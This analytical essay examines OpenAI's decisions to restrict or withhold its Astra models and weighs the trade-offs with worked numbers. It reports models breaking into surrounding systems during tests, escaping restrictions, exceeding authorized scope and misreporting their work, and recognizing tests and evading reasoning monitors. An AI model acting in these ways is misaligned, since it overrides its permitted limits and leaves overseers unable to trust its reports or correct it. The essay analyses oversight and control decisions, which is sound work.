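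OpenAI restricted Astra even though it trusted the model no less than earlier ones and called it its most aligned model to date. One set of tests gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI was concerned partly about misuse by malicious users.

The betrayal calculation gives another reason to restrict a model even if it seems more loyal. If Astra were half as likely as Sol to take a harmful action on its own but could do ten times as much damage, its expected harm per task would be five times as high.

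The result of zero also needs caution, because a model that never cheats in 300 tests could still have a true cheating rate as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, and it may behave better when it recognizes a test. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that OpenAI's evidence does not justify some of its claims about Astra's alignment, and that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* similarly points out that a model can do better on tests of its behaviour while its written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

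Better alignment can also increase the total risk if it leads people to use a model more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* tells customers that they can delegate tasks to the model with greater confidence. Suppose an older model takes a harmful action in one out of 100,000 tasks, and customers give it 10 million tasks a month. It will take about 100 harmful actions a month. If a better model halves the rate but customers give it 50 million tasks a month, it will take about 250. Each customer is right to trust the new model more, even though the developer has more incidents to handle.

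OpenAI responded mainly by monitoring the model in use. It runs automatic checks on the model's reasoning and actions, which can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its authority. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

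False alarms could greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose the model oversteps its authority in 100 of a million tasks, and the monitor catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The monitor will then pause about 10,000 harmless tasks, so fewer than one pause in 100 will be justified. In ChatGPT, a user may be asked to review a flagged action before the model continues. A user who has seen dozens of false alarms may well approve the next flagged action without reading it.

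### A model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains in The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* that the model fell short in staying within its authorized scope and in telling users what work it had done. Ray (2026) also reports the decision in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

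The model's strengths seem to have contributed to the first problem. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), which draws on reports by Wired and Ars Technica, OpenAI designed it to work more independently and not give up easily. In tests it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. *AI Development and Testing, and Humans* (2026), a blog post that names no sources, describes the model as better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra.

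Exceeding authority and misreporting are worse together than either would be alone. If a finance minister exceeds his authority but reports it honestly, the prime minister can reverse the decision and set tighter limits. If he also misreports what he did, she may never learn that she needs to do this.

OpenAI may still benefit from the ability it built. Origo reports that OpenAI may use the underlying model for further training, which could lead to new models. This makes sense if the bad behaviour came from the later stages of training, which OpenAI can redo, but the new models could inherit the behaviour if it came from the underlying model.

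OpenAI released a successor on November 17. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and had only recently resumed it, after cutting off their internet access. It restricted the models' access so that it could keep making them more capable.

The new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost per task, according to OpenAI figures in ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found the new model about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work.

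Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The problem may have been much milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have been less willing to cancel a second release. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell which explanation is right.

| Model | What it could do | Main reason for distrust | What OpenAI withheld | What OpenAI kept or allowed | Main cost |
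|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | Original mathematics over long periods | Broke out of its restrictions | All internal use, for a time | Limited, monitored internal use | Lost working time and needless interruptions |
| GPT-6 Astra | Find and exploit unknown security flaws | Damage it could do, alone or through misuse | Advanced hacking functions for most users | General release | Delayed training and false alarms |
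| GPT-6.1 Astra | Longer tasks without help | Exceeded its scope and misreported its work | Release | Possibly the underlying model | A planned October launch |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Better professional work at lower cost | Left out known obstacles, harder to monitor | Some hacking functions, for all but a smaller approved group | General release | Narrower access for security work |

### How much ability developers give up

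These decisions support the view that an AI developer will sometimes hold back an able model it doesn't trust. OpenAI stopped using a model that had solved a famous problem, and cancelled a launch just before a conference where developers expected major announcements. It did so while competing closely with Anthropic, so close competition doesn't always stop an AI developer from holding back a model.

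OpenAI may hold back a model only when it has seen that model fail and has another that is nearly as good. After OpenAI shelved the successor to GPT-6 Astra, customers could still use Astra, and they waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for something better. Suppose the shelved model would have earned OpenAI 100 a year and the existing one earned 90. A seven-week delay would cost OpenAI about 1.3. With no other model to sell, the same delay would cost about 13.5, so OpenAI would have to expect ten times as much harm from releasing the model to justify waiting.

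The long-running model is the best evidence against this view, because earlier models could not have replaced it on the hardest problems. However, OpenAI paused only a limited internal trial, not a paid product, and restored access once it had better safeguards.

OpenAI also does not always wait for a failure before it acts. In August, it slowed work on Astra when it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability, more than three weeks before it confirmed that level. But this doubt was about the model's abilities, which a developer can measure more easily than its goals.

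GPT-6.2 Astra raised the second kind of doubt. According to the safety report quoted by thezvi, it showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither finding shows that the model would betray anyone, but both make its good results less reassuring. OpenAI still released the model, with tighter access to some functions and expanded monitoring.

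The narrower view seems more likely to be right on this evidence. OpenAI withheld a model from sale after seeing it exceed its authority and misreport its work, but did not do so when the warning was that such behaviour would be harder to detect. The evidence can't settle the question, because it covers one company and consists mostly of problems that the company noticed and chose to disclose. It would not include cases in which a developer trusted a disloyal model without noticing the disloyalty.

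### When there is no close substitute

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, a fictional company's oversight committee must decide whether to keep using its ablest AI system, which may be working against the company, or go back to a weaker one that it trusts more. A Chinese rival is only months behind. The scenario has an ending for each choice, so it is useful as a thought experiment but not as evidence of what a real committee would do.

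Suppose staying ahead of the rival is worth 100 to the company and falling behind is worth 20. The trusted system gives the company a 40% chance of staying ahead, and the suspect one gives it a 90% chance. If the suspect system is hostile, the company ends up with 0. The trusted system is then worth 52 on average, and the suspect one is worth 92 on average if it is not hostile. The committee should keep using the suspect system unless it puts the chance of hostility above about 43%.

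With a much larger lead, the chances of staying ahead might be 90% with the trusted system and 98% with the suspect one. The committee should then switch to the trusted system if the chance that the suspect one is hostile is above about 6.5%. Its evidence about the suspect system may be the same in both cases.

The public may care much less than the company does about who wins. If the rival's victory would be worth 80 to the public and the company's would be worth 100, the public would want the committee to switch at about 10%, even in the close race. That figure assumes the rival's system is safe. If it is just as suspect as the company's, the public gains less from the company's restraint.

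A company could promise to hold back a model it does not trust only while it has a clear lead. This promise would be easier to keep than an unconditional one, because it would not apply when holding back would hurt the company most. But if two companies made this promise and neither had a clear lead, neither would have to hold back. They could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, as long as each could check that the other had stopped.
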